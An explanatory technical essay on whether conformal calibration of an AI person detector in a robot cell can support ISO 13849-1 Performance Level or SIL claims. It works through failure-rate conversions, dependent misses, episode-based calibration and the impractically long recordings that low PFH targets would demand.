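A safety function runs from sensing an event to the machine's reaction. In the robot cell, it includes the camera, the detector, the controller and the brakes. *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the PFH of such a function as the average frequency of its dangerous failures over a given period. The abbreviation comes from an older name, "probability of dangerous failure per hour". The current edition of ISO 13849-1 dropped that name without changing anything technical, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV).

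ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls and has five Performance Levels (PL), a to e. IEC 62061, another machinery standard, has three Safety Integrity Levels (SIL). The SILs come from IEC 61508, a general standard for all industries, which also has a stricter fourth level.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Matching SIL | Entries the detector may miss, at 60 entries an hour |
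|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 in 600,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 in 6 million |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 in 20 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 in 60 million |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1 in 600 million |

The PL bands come from *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide by the German electrical industry association ZVEI based on the draft of the current ISO edition. The SIL bands come from the testing company Intertek (2026), which quotes the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. That is still the published edition, although *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue page of the Albanian standards body DPS, lists the third edition of part 2 as up for final approval. The last column shows the upper limit of each band, calculated by simple division.

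The common target for collaborative robots is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (114 years of nonstop operation), the upper limit of PL d and SIL 2. This target applies to the whole safety function. Engineers add up the PFH values of its parts, so the detector can account for only a share of the allowed failure rate.

A demand is an event that makes a safety function act. In low-demand mode there is at most one demand a year, and in high-demand mode there are more. A robot cell with 60 entries an hour is far into high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the machine safe all the time as part of normal operation. Low-demand functions, which Intertek notes may sit idle for years, have a different measure, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFD). It lies between 1% and 10% for SIL 1, and between 0.1% and 1% for SIL 2.

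A miss rate of 0.9% per entry is in the SIL 2 band for PFD, but a supplier cannot claim SIL 2 from that alone, because failures per hour also depend on how often people enter. According to *hazardous event rate*, an article from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the PFD and per-hour scales agree when there is one demand every 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. At that frequency, 0.9% per demand is 9 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is also in the SIL 2 band. At 60 entries an hour, it is 0.54 failures per hour, or 600,000 times as many. ISO 13849-1 does not cover low-demand functions.

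### From entries to failures

The conversion is a multiplication:

dangerous misses per hour = demands per hour × probability that the detector misses the person until it is too late.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, apply the same multiplication to industrial plants. If no other protection backs up the safety function, the demand rate times the PFD must not exceed the tolerable frequency of accidents. In their example, the allowed PFD falls from 0.5% at two demands a year to 0.05% at twenty.

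With 60 entries an hour and a 1% chance of missing each, the expected rate is 0.6 dangerous misses per hour, 600,000 times the limit for PL d. This average is correct even if misses come in clusters, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. But it doesn't show whether misses are clustered, and one worker in an unusual coverall could account for all of a month's misses.

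With hardware faults, doubling the number of entries doesn't double the number of accidents. Suppose a relay in the brake circuit welds shut once in a million hours on average. The next person to enter faces an arm that won't stop, and the fault is discovered. It hardly matters whether that person arrives after a minute or an hour. Analog Devices gives the general limit that hazardous events can't be more frequent than dangerous undetected failures. But when a detector misses a worker, no part has broken and nobody repairs anything. The detector may well miss the next worker who looks the same, so the number of dangerous misses rises in proportion to the number of entries.

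The demand rate may be lower than the entry rate. IEC counts as demands only events in which someone would come to harm without the safety function, and notes that these can occur less often than the function is triggered. If the arm is at the far end of its track for most entries, perhaps only six of the 60 hourly entries are demands. The engineer can't multiply six by the miss rate for all entries, because workers may be harder to detect in those six. They might be bending down right next to the arm, for example. If all the misses occur in those six entries, their miss rate is ten times the overall rate, and the number of failures per hour is the same as before.

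### How many images there are before it is too late

According to the DGUV guide, the specification of a safety function must state the triggering event, the demand rate and the permitted response time. For a camera, the response time determines how many chances the detector gets to find a person.

The white paper *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, Fraunhofer IKS) sets a limit of 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 metres a second for moving hands and feet. Suppose the monitored zone begins 1.44 metres from the space the arm can reach. A worker walking at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. If processing an image and stopping the arm take 0.6 seconds, the detector has 0.3 seconds to find the worker, which is nine images at 30 images a second.

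If a single alarm stops the arm, the detector fails this demand only by missing the worker in all nine images. The number of images depends heavily on the worker's speed. Someone lunging forward at 2 metres a second covers the distance in 0.72 seconds, which leaves time for only three.

### What a 1% miss rate says about nine misses in a row

Suppose the probability of a miss is at most 1% for each of the nine images. If misses are independent, the probability of nine in a row is at most 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸. Without independence, the only guaranteed limit is 1%, because nine misses in a row can't be more probable than a miss in any single image. At 60 entries an hour, the first limit means one dangerous miss in more than a trillion years and the second means one every 100 minutes, and the conformal theorem doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

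The first figure can be badly wrong if a few workers are harder to detect than the rest. Suppose 1% of the workers who enter are hard to see, and the detector misses them in 90% of images but misses everyone else in only 0.1%. The average miss rate is still about 1%. Suppose also that misses of the same worker are independent between images, an assumption that favors the detector. The detector then misses a hard-to-see worker in all nine images with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. This happens in 0.39% of all entries, or about once every four hours.

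The table gives the probability that the detector misses a worker in every image before the deadline:

| Images before the deadline | All misses independent | 1% of workers hard to see | Same 1% of workers always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.73% | 1% |
| 9 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.39% | 1% |
| 30 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.04% | 1% |

Extra images help with the hard-to-see workers, but slowly. The detector would need 127 images to get below the limit for PL d. That takes 4.2 seconds, in which a worker can walk almost seven metres. If the detector always misses the same workers, extra images don't help.

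Suppose each worker has their own miss rate p, and images of the same worker are independent. The probability of n misses in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all workers. For two or more images, this is larger than the n-th power of the average p, unless p is the same for everyone. Raising the overall miss rate to the n-th power therefore understates the risk of consecutive misses when some workers are harder to detect than others.

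Even the 1% limit holds only if the calibration images came from the time before the deadline. Suppose they came from whole 30-second visits of 900 images each. A detector might miss each worker in the first nine images, when only part of the body is in view, and detect the worker in the other 891. Its miss rate would be exactly 1%, but it would fail on every demand, 60 times an hour.

### The Fraunhofer calculation

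Kurzidem and colleagues used the power formula in their white paper on developing a person detector for a robot arm in a production hall. The arm has to stop for people but not for driverless vehicles, and three ceiling cameras watch it from different angles. After a risk assessment, they set a target of PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

Their test set had 2,520 images, in which they had marked people 7,532 times. The detector missed 1,897 of these, a rate of 0.2518. They had looked for situations in which detectors struggle, and the test set includes half-hidden and fully covered people, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. A rate of 0.2518 is far from 10⁻⁵, but they point out that the machine does not have to act on single images. They look for the smallest n that satisfies

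0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵.

The left-hand side is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight images and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine. They conclude that combining nine consecutive images would meet the requirement.

They add that this works only if the samples are statistically independent, which they explain means no systematic errors. But the white paper also describes errors that persist from image to image, such as when a person bends down to tie a shoe or carries a box that hides most of their body. The researchers also warn that a detector may not recognise a person in a fire protection suit. Tying a shoe can take five seconds, which is 150 nearly identical images at 30 images a second, and a suit looks the same in every image. Nine images of such a person therefore provide little more information than one.

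The comparison also mixes units. The left-hand side is the probability of missing a person throughout one nine-image window, while the target is a number of failures per hour. At 60 entries an hour and with independent misses, the rate is 60 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour. That is 24 times the limit for PL b and too high even for PL a. The original comparison would be right only with fewer than about 2.5 entries an hour. If misses are fully dependent, so that the detector misses a person in all nine images or in none, the rate is 60 × 0.2518, or about 15 per hour.

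The units are easy to correct. If misses were independent, taking 12 images instead of nine would meet the target at 60 entries an hour, and the extra three would take a tenth of a second. However, no number of images corrects for dependence between misses. If one entry in 1,000 is by someone the detector never recognises, there are 0.06 dangerous misses per hour at that rate, which is 6,000 times the limit for PL b.

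Kurzidem and colleagues do not present the nine-image rule as a finished safety case. They plan another round of development, and their design also includes a motion detector that does not use AI. The motion detector and the extra cameras help more than extra images because they can detect a person the first camera keeps missing. For example, a worker hidden from one camera by a box may be visible to another. But an unfamiliar suit looks unfamiliar from every angle, and a motion detector may miss someone who keeps still. Multiplying miss rates across cameras or sensors therefore relies on the same unproven assumption of independence as multiplying them across images.

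### People who stand still fill the recordings

Images drawn at random from a recording show long visits far more often than short ones. A worker who stands at the bench for three minutes appears in 5,400 images and one who crosses the zone in two seconds appears in 60, although each visit places one demand on the detector.

Suppose that in 100 visits, 90 people walk through in two seconds and ten stand at the bench for three minutes. The walkers appear in only 5,400 of the 59,400 images, or 9%. Suppose also that the detector always finds the people at the bench but misses nine of the walkers in every image. It misses people in 540 images, or 0.9% of the total, which is within a 1% bound, but it misses 9% of the visits. At 60 entries an hour, that is 5.4 dangerous misses per hour. An engineer working from a 1% miss rate would calculate 0.6, a ninth of that, even after assuming that misses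 within a visit are fully dependent.

Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The miss rate over all images weights each visit by its length. The bias can also make the detector look worse than it is. If the detector finds everyone on entry but loses the ten people at the bench for half of their stay, it misses people in 45% of the images.

Taking one random image from each visit, much as Luo and colleagues did with their driving scenes, removes this bias because every visit then counts once. In the example with the walkers, the measured miss rate would be the correct 9%. Giving every clip the same total weight has the same effect. But neither method helps with the detector that misses everyone in the first nine of 900 images. One random image from each visit would still give a miss rate of 1%, because most of the images come after the deadline.

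### Calibrating on whole episodes

Both problems disappear if the engineer calibrates on whole visits, or episodes, and asks of each whether the detector would have stopped the arm in time. The rank rule needs only one score per example, and the example can be a whole episode:

1. Record n episodes and find the deadline in each, which is the last image that still leaves enough time to stop the arm.
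2. Run the detector on every image from the person's arrival up to the deadline, and keep the highest alarm score. This is the episode's score.
3. Set the threshold by applying the rank rule to the n episode scores, with α now the largest acceptable probability of missing an episode.

The arm fails to stop in time exactly when every image before the deadline scores below the threshold, which is the same as the episode's score being below it. If a new episode is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the rank argument limits the probability of this to at most α. The images within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because the argument uses only one score per episode. Each episode therefore counts equally, however long the visit, and images after the deadline don't affect its score.

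Multiplying α by the number of demands per hour then gives a valid bound on the average number of dangerous misses per hour. With 999 episodes, a 1% budget and 60 entries an hour, the bound is 0.6. This is no better than the figure for fully dependent images, but it no longer requires an assumption about how misses follow one another. It is still far too high for any Performance Level, and under the rank rule, limiting the miss rate to one in 60 million entries would take about 60 million recorded episodes.

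Like the earlier bounds, this one is an average over calibration sets, and it holds only if the episodes are exchangeable.

The bound for each episode, like the bound for images that contain people, does not depend on the amount of traffic. Luo and colleagues tested the same property of their warning system by deleting safe examples from their calibration data, which raised the share of unsafe ones, and found no qualitative change in performance. The hourly bound for the robot cell still changes with traffic. If entries rise from 60 to 120 an hour and the new visits resemble the old ones, the bound per episode stays at 1% and the hourly bound doubles to 1.2.

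Calibrating on episodes can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the alarm scores in the nine images before the deadline are 0.05, 0.12, 0.31, 0.22, 0.44, 0.18, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector misses the worker in eight of the nine images, but the alarm on the seventh stops the arm in time. Calibration on single images would count the eight misses and push the threshold down. Calibration on episodes uses only the highest score, 0.52, so this episode counts as detected and doesn't lower the threshold. For the same budget, calibration on episodes will usually give a higher threshold and fewer unnecessary stops, although the budget then applies to episodes rather than images.

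The engineer can adapt the method to other stopping rules. If the arm stops only after two alarms in a row, the engineer takes the lower score in each pair of consecutive images and keeps the highest of these. In the example, the best pair is 0.52 and 0.40, so the episode's score falls from 0.52 to 0.40. If there are three cameras and any of them can stop the arm, the episode's score is the highest from all three. The calibration then accounts for workers whom all three cameras miss, without multiplying miss rates.

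### When the arm starts again

The best score before the deadline shows only whether the arm first stops in time. Suppose a worker walks in upright, scores 0.90 and stops the arm, then crouches behind the bench, where the score stays below the threshold. If the arm restarts automatically once the detector no longer finds anyone, it will move with the worker beside it. The calibration above would still count this episode as a success because the worker scored 0.90 before the deadline.

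One solution is to keep the arm stopped until someone presses a reset button from a place where they can see that the zone is empty. The calibration then needs to cover only the time before the deadline. The DGUV guide lists restart conditions among the things the specification has to define.

If production requires an automatic restart, the episode's score has to cover the whole visit. Suppose the arm restarts after 60 images (two seconds) without an alarm. The engineer takes the highest alarm score in each stretch of 60 consecutive images while the worker is in the zone, and the highest among the images before the first deadline. The episode's score is the lowest of these values. If it is at or above the threshold, the arm stops in time and does not restart until the worker has left. Lowering the threshold never turns a success into a failure, so the rank rule still applies. Longer visits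 are now more likely to fail, as they should be, because they contain more stretches in which the detector could lose the worker and the arm could restart.

The recordings must also resemble conditions when the detector controls the arm. If a light curtain stops the arm at every entry during recording, the images show workers approaching a stationary arm. In use, the arm keeps moving until the detector finds someone, and people may approach it differently. Luo and colleagues suggest further study of how a warning system affects the behaviour it is meant to predict. An engineer could record with the arm following its normal path at a harmless speed, but workers may still behave differently around a slow arm, and the episode bound would then need an allowance for distribution shift.

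## Could such a bound support a safety integrity claim?

A safety integrity claim is a manufacturer's statement that a safety function meets a particular Performance Level or SIL. An assessor will want evidence for the claim, and a bound from 999 recorded episodes still allows 0.6 dangerous misses an hour. More recordings would lower the bound, and the amount of recording needed to reach the limit for PL d does not depend on how busy the cell is.

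### A million hours of recordings

With a loss of at most 1, CRC can't certify a risk limit below 1/(n + 1) from n episodes, even if the detector misses nobody in them. At 60 entries an hour, the PL d limit allows a miss probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per entry. Certifying that limit would require about 60 million episodes, or about a million hours of recording.

A quieter cell doesn't shorten the recording. With six entries an hour, the budget per entry is ten times larger and six million episodes are enough, but they arrive ten times more slowly. If D people enter per hour, the engineer needs about D/PFH episodes and collects D of them per hour, so D cancels out:

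recording time ≥ 1/PFH.

This is the minimum for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. By the binomial formula, 95% confidence in one particular threshold requires about three times as many episodes.

| Performance Level | Upper limit of PFH | Shortest recording, average guarantee | Shortest recording, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 34 years |
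| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 342 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 1,141 years | 3,417 years |

The table assumes a single cell that runs day and night, and it allocates the entire allowed failure rate to the detector. If the controller and the brakes account for half of that rate, the times in the table double.

No factory stays the same for 114 years, so the early episodes would stop being exchangeable with new ones long before the recording was complete. Even a complete recording might not give a usable threshold. With 60 million episodes the rank rule uses k = 1, so the threshold is the lowest episode score. If the detector returns no box before the deadline in even one episode, the threshold is zero and the arm never moves.

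### With too few examples, the arm has to stop

With fewer than 60 million episodes, the rank rule stops the arm every time. Luo and colleagues examined whether another rule could do better. Their Proposition 2, mentioned earlier, covers any warning rule that looks only at how a new score ranks among the scores of T unsafe examples. The proof is short:

1. With probability γ, the rule decides by a fixed function of the rank. Otherwise it warns regardless.
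2. Suppose the function gives no warning for at least one rank. An unsafe situation has that rank with probability 1/(T + 1), so the miss rate is at least γ/(T + 1).
3. The miss rate must not exceed the limit ε, so γ is at most (T + 1)ε.
4. The rule warns regardless with probability 1 − γ, in safe situations too. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 1 − (T + 1)ε.

If the function warns at every rank, the false-alarm rate is 100%. With 9,999 episodes and the PL d budget, the lower limit on the false-alarm rate is 99.98%, so the arm could keep moving in at most one in 6,000 situations where the floor is empty. With 30 million episodes, it would still have to stop in half of those situations.

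Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for every rule, including those that use the scores themselves. The two-factory argument, which showed why no useful guarantee can hold for each individual image, gives almost the same result here. If one entry in T + 1 at a factory is by a worker whose recording looks exactly like one of an empty floor, the chance that none of the T calibration episodes shows such a worker is more than 1/e, or 37%. The rule then has no sign that these workers exist, yet it must keep the overall miss rate within ε, so it can let the arm move on an empty floor with a probability of at most e(T + 1)ε. With 9,999 episodes, that is about one time in 2,200.

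An engineer who wants to use far less data therefore has to assume something about the people who do not appear in it.

### Testing software for rare failures

Software engineers had met this obstacle by 1993, when Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

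Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ "moderate". By that scale, every Performance Level except PL e requires only moderate reliability. Even that is hard to demonstrate for a robot cell because there are so few copies to test. Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten, and ten cells would still need 11 years to reach the minimum for PL d.

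They also consider accelerated testing. A system that receives ten inputs a second in service can hardly be tested faster than it runs. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. For a robot cell with one entry a minute, having actors stage an entry every ten seconds would cut the time for 60 million entries from 114 years to 19. But the staged entries would not be exchangeable with real ones, because actors who walk in and out all day do not behave like workers doing a job.

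Butler and Finelli add that someone must judge whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For a detector, this means labelling each episode. At ten seconds each, 60 million episodes would take one annotator 167,000 hours, or about 83 years of full-time work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit with Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure will run for another t hours with probability

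t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Suppose the detector's threshold is the lowest of n recorded episode scores. The robot arm then stops in time for all of the next m visitors exactly when the lowest of all n + m scores is among the first n. If all the episodes are exchangeable and no scores tie, this has probability n/(n + m). This conformal result matches the Bayesian formula but doesn't need Bayesian assumptions. The chance of going as long again without a miss is therefore one half, and after 1,000 hours of recording, the chance of a million hours without a miss is about 0.1%.

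Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can justify more confidence before testing, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it helps only modestly. In one of their examples, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

### When one label is wrong

At ordinary budgets, a few mislabelled images lower the threshold slightly, but at the PL d budget a single one can reduce it to zero and so stop the machine permanently. This happens if an annotator marks one empty floor among the 60 million episodes as containing a person and the detector correctly gives it a score of zero. Recording for longer doesn't help, because the number of wrong labels grows along with the number of misses the rule allows. The share of such errors has to stay below 1.7 ×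 10⁻⁸.

Calibration can't account for people whom the annotators overlook. If the annotators overlook one visitor in a million and the detector misses the same people, then at 60 entries an hour this adds 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, which is 60 times the limit for PL d.

### Assumptions that shorten the recording

A manufacturer with many customers can pool their recordings. A thousand cells would collect a million hours in about six weeks, and 100 cells could collect the 10,000 hours needed for PL a in just over four days. The bound is still distribution-free, but it now describes an entry picked at random from the whole fleet. An average of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour over 1,000 cells allows one cell to have a dangerous miss every 1,000 hours if the others have none. To apply the average to a particular cell, the engineer must assume that all cells are alike. Without this assumption,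 each site counts as one example, and a bound for a new site would require a calibration set of 60 million sites.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that similarity between products or sites is easy to establish. They note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to measure the relevant differences. They also calculate that, with no prior knowledge, a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding the next time. By the same formula, a detector that has met its target at 20 sites has about a one in 22 chance of failing to meet it at the next. This assumes that someone could tell whether the detector had met a target of one miss in a million hours at the first 20 sites.

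Simulation removes the shortage of episodes. If each simulated episode has nine images before the deadline and a computer processes 1,000 images a second, 60 million episodes take just over six days. The resulting bound holds for new episodes from the same simulator without further assumptions. For real workers, the engineer has to add to the bound the total-variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real losses, and this distance must be well below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. If one real entry in a million involves something the simulator never produces, such as a worker under a tarpaulin, the detector could exceed the PL d limit by a factor of 60. Verifying that the simulator leaves out nothing that matters at this level would require about as many real episodes as the simulation was meant to replace.

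Extreme-value statistics can be used to extrapolate from a small sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. An engineer could similarly fit a curve to the lowest episode scores. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 episodes score below 0.20 and ten score below 0.10, so halving the score divides the share of episodes by ten. If the pattern continues, a threshold of about 0.0036 would miss 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ of entries.

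The fitted curve may not hold for misses rarer than those in the data. If one worker in 100,000 wears a suit that the detector never recognises, their episodes score zero and the miss rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per entry, 600 times the budget. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 episodes include no such worker, in which case the curve would fit just as well. The extrapolation assumes that the rarest misses have the same causes as the more common ones, so the result is no longer distribution-free.

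There is some evidence from software against this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging and extended the trend to the roughly 10⁻¹⁵ that their aviation example requires. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli see little reason to believe that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates remains accurate at extremely low ones.

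### Two sensors instead of one

Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, seems to reduce the recording time most. If the camera and the radar miss people independently, each can miss up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of entries, because the product of the two rates is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. A budget of that size needs 7,745 episodes, or 129 hours of recording, so the minimum would fall from 114 years to less than a week.

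Each sensor's bound is distribution-free, but multiplying the two bounds assumes that the sensors miss people independently. If their misses always coincide, the pair misses as many people as one sensor does, and the bound is 0.0077 dangerous misses per hour, over 7,000 times the limit for PL d. Calibrating the pair as one system, as with the three cameras earlier, avoids the independence assumption but again takes 60 million episodes.

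Butler and Finelli analysed the same idea for software, where separate teams write versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. In one of their examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. On the machinery scale, that would justify a claim of PL e for a system that is really at the boundary between PL a and PL b.

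Direct evidence also shows that independently written programs fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for all versions, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Similarly, some workers are harder to see than others, so when one camera misses a worker, the next is more likely to miss that worker too.

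A camera and a radar differ more than two programs written from one specification, and darkness can make the camera miss a person without affecting the radar, so the sensors' misses may be much closer to independent than the programs' failures. But a steel rack can hide a worker from both sensors, and a test of a few weeks can't show whether this happens once in 60 million entries or once in 100,000. A second sensor is still worth installing, even if nobody can reliably quantify the improvement.

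### What the standards count as evidence

Even if a manufacturer had a valid bound of 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, it would not fit easily into the usual PFH calculation. Engineers normally calculate a PFH from random hardware failures, such as the welded relay. They deal with systematic faults, which are in the design from the start, through rules for development and testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention a similar division in aviation, where the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour excludes software faults.

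A detector that never recognises a person in a grey coverall has a systematic fault in this sense. A camera's electronics could therefore have a PFH of 10⁻⁷ while the detector running on them misses one visitor in 100. A buyer cannot infer that miss rate from the PFH.

The standards allow statistical evidence about software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, in which testers run a program on inputs that represent its expected use and count the failures. It highly recommends these tests for validation at SIL 4. Part 7 notes that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

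IEC TS 62998-1, which covers sensors that protect people, is the specification closest to a safety camera. IEC (2019) says in its summary that the specification pays special attention to "dependability of the detection capability". Its scope therefore includes missed people, whom a hardware PFH leaves out. According to IEC, it also defines environmental influences and tests for indoor and outdoor use, and its performance classes correspond to existing PLs and SILs. But it does not cover "proven in use", the route in IEC 61508-2 for relying on a product's operating history, so a manufacturer with a million pooled hours would have to justify relying on them in some other way.

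Part 3 (IEC, 2023) gives guidance on using algorithms to achieve suitable detection capability. Part 1 is under revision, and IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a catalogue page for the draft European edition, still describes a correlation with PL and SIL.

Kurzidem and colleagues, who list the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 among the standards relevant to their robot arm, write that the available standards contain no explicit method for using machine learning in safety-critical applications. Recent updates mainly require AI to meet the same requirements as conventional software, and give little guidance on which metrics would show that it does. When Kurzidem and colleagues compared a miss rate with PL b, they used an ordinary test result without a conformal bound.

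ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool. It is informative and imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko notes in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow. The scope of Part 1, given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes requirements for AI within a safety-related function. Part 3 will contain worked examples. It was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

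Until such requirements exist, a manufacturer that submits a conformal bound has to persuade the assessor case by case. The assessor could reasonably ask how the episodes were chosen, who labelled them and what has changed since.

### Uses that need less evidence

The most straightforward use of the bound is to choose the detector's threshold when a cell goes into service. At 60 entries an hour, an engineer can record 999 episodes in about 17 hours, calibrate the threshold for a miss rate of at most 1%, and measure how often the arm stops when nobody is there. This is a better basis for the threshold than a default of 0.5, provided that a separate safeguard protects the worker.

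A laser scanner with its own PL rating could provide that protection. The camera slows the arm when somebody approaches, and the scanner stops it if the person comes too close. TR 5469 covers this arrangement as a conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment. If the camera misses someone, the arm stops abruptly instead of slowing down first. With a 1% budget and 60 entries an hour, the conformal bound limits such stops to an average of 0.6 an hour, which a production manager can use. The engineer should still design the scanner to handle every entry, as if the camera were absent.

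Calibration can also rule a detector out. Butler and Finelli observe that experiments can show a reliability model is wrong when failures are frequent enough to measure, but can't confirm a good model when failures are too rare to observe. An engineer can reject a detector after a week of recording if it keeps its miss rate within a 1% budget only by stopping the arm all day. A detector that meets the budget comfortably has still only passed a test 600,000 times less strict than PL d.

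A supplier who quotes the 1% on a data sheet should also state that it is an average per entry, where and when the calibration episodes were recorded, and which software version processed them. The supplier should list the figure on a separate line from the PFH, with no Performance Level beside it.
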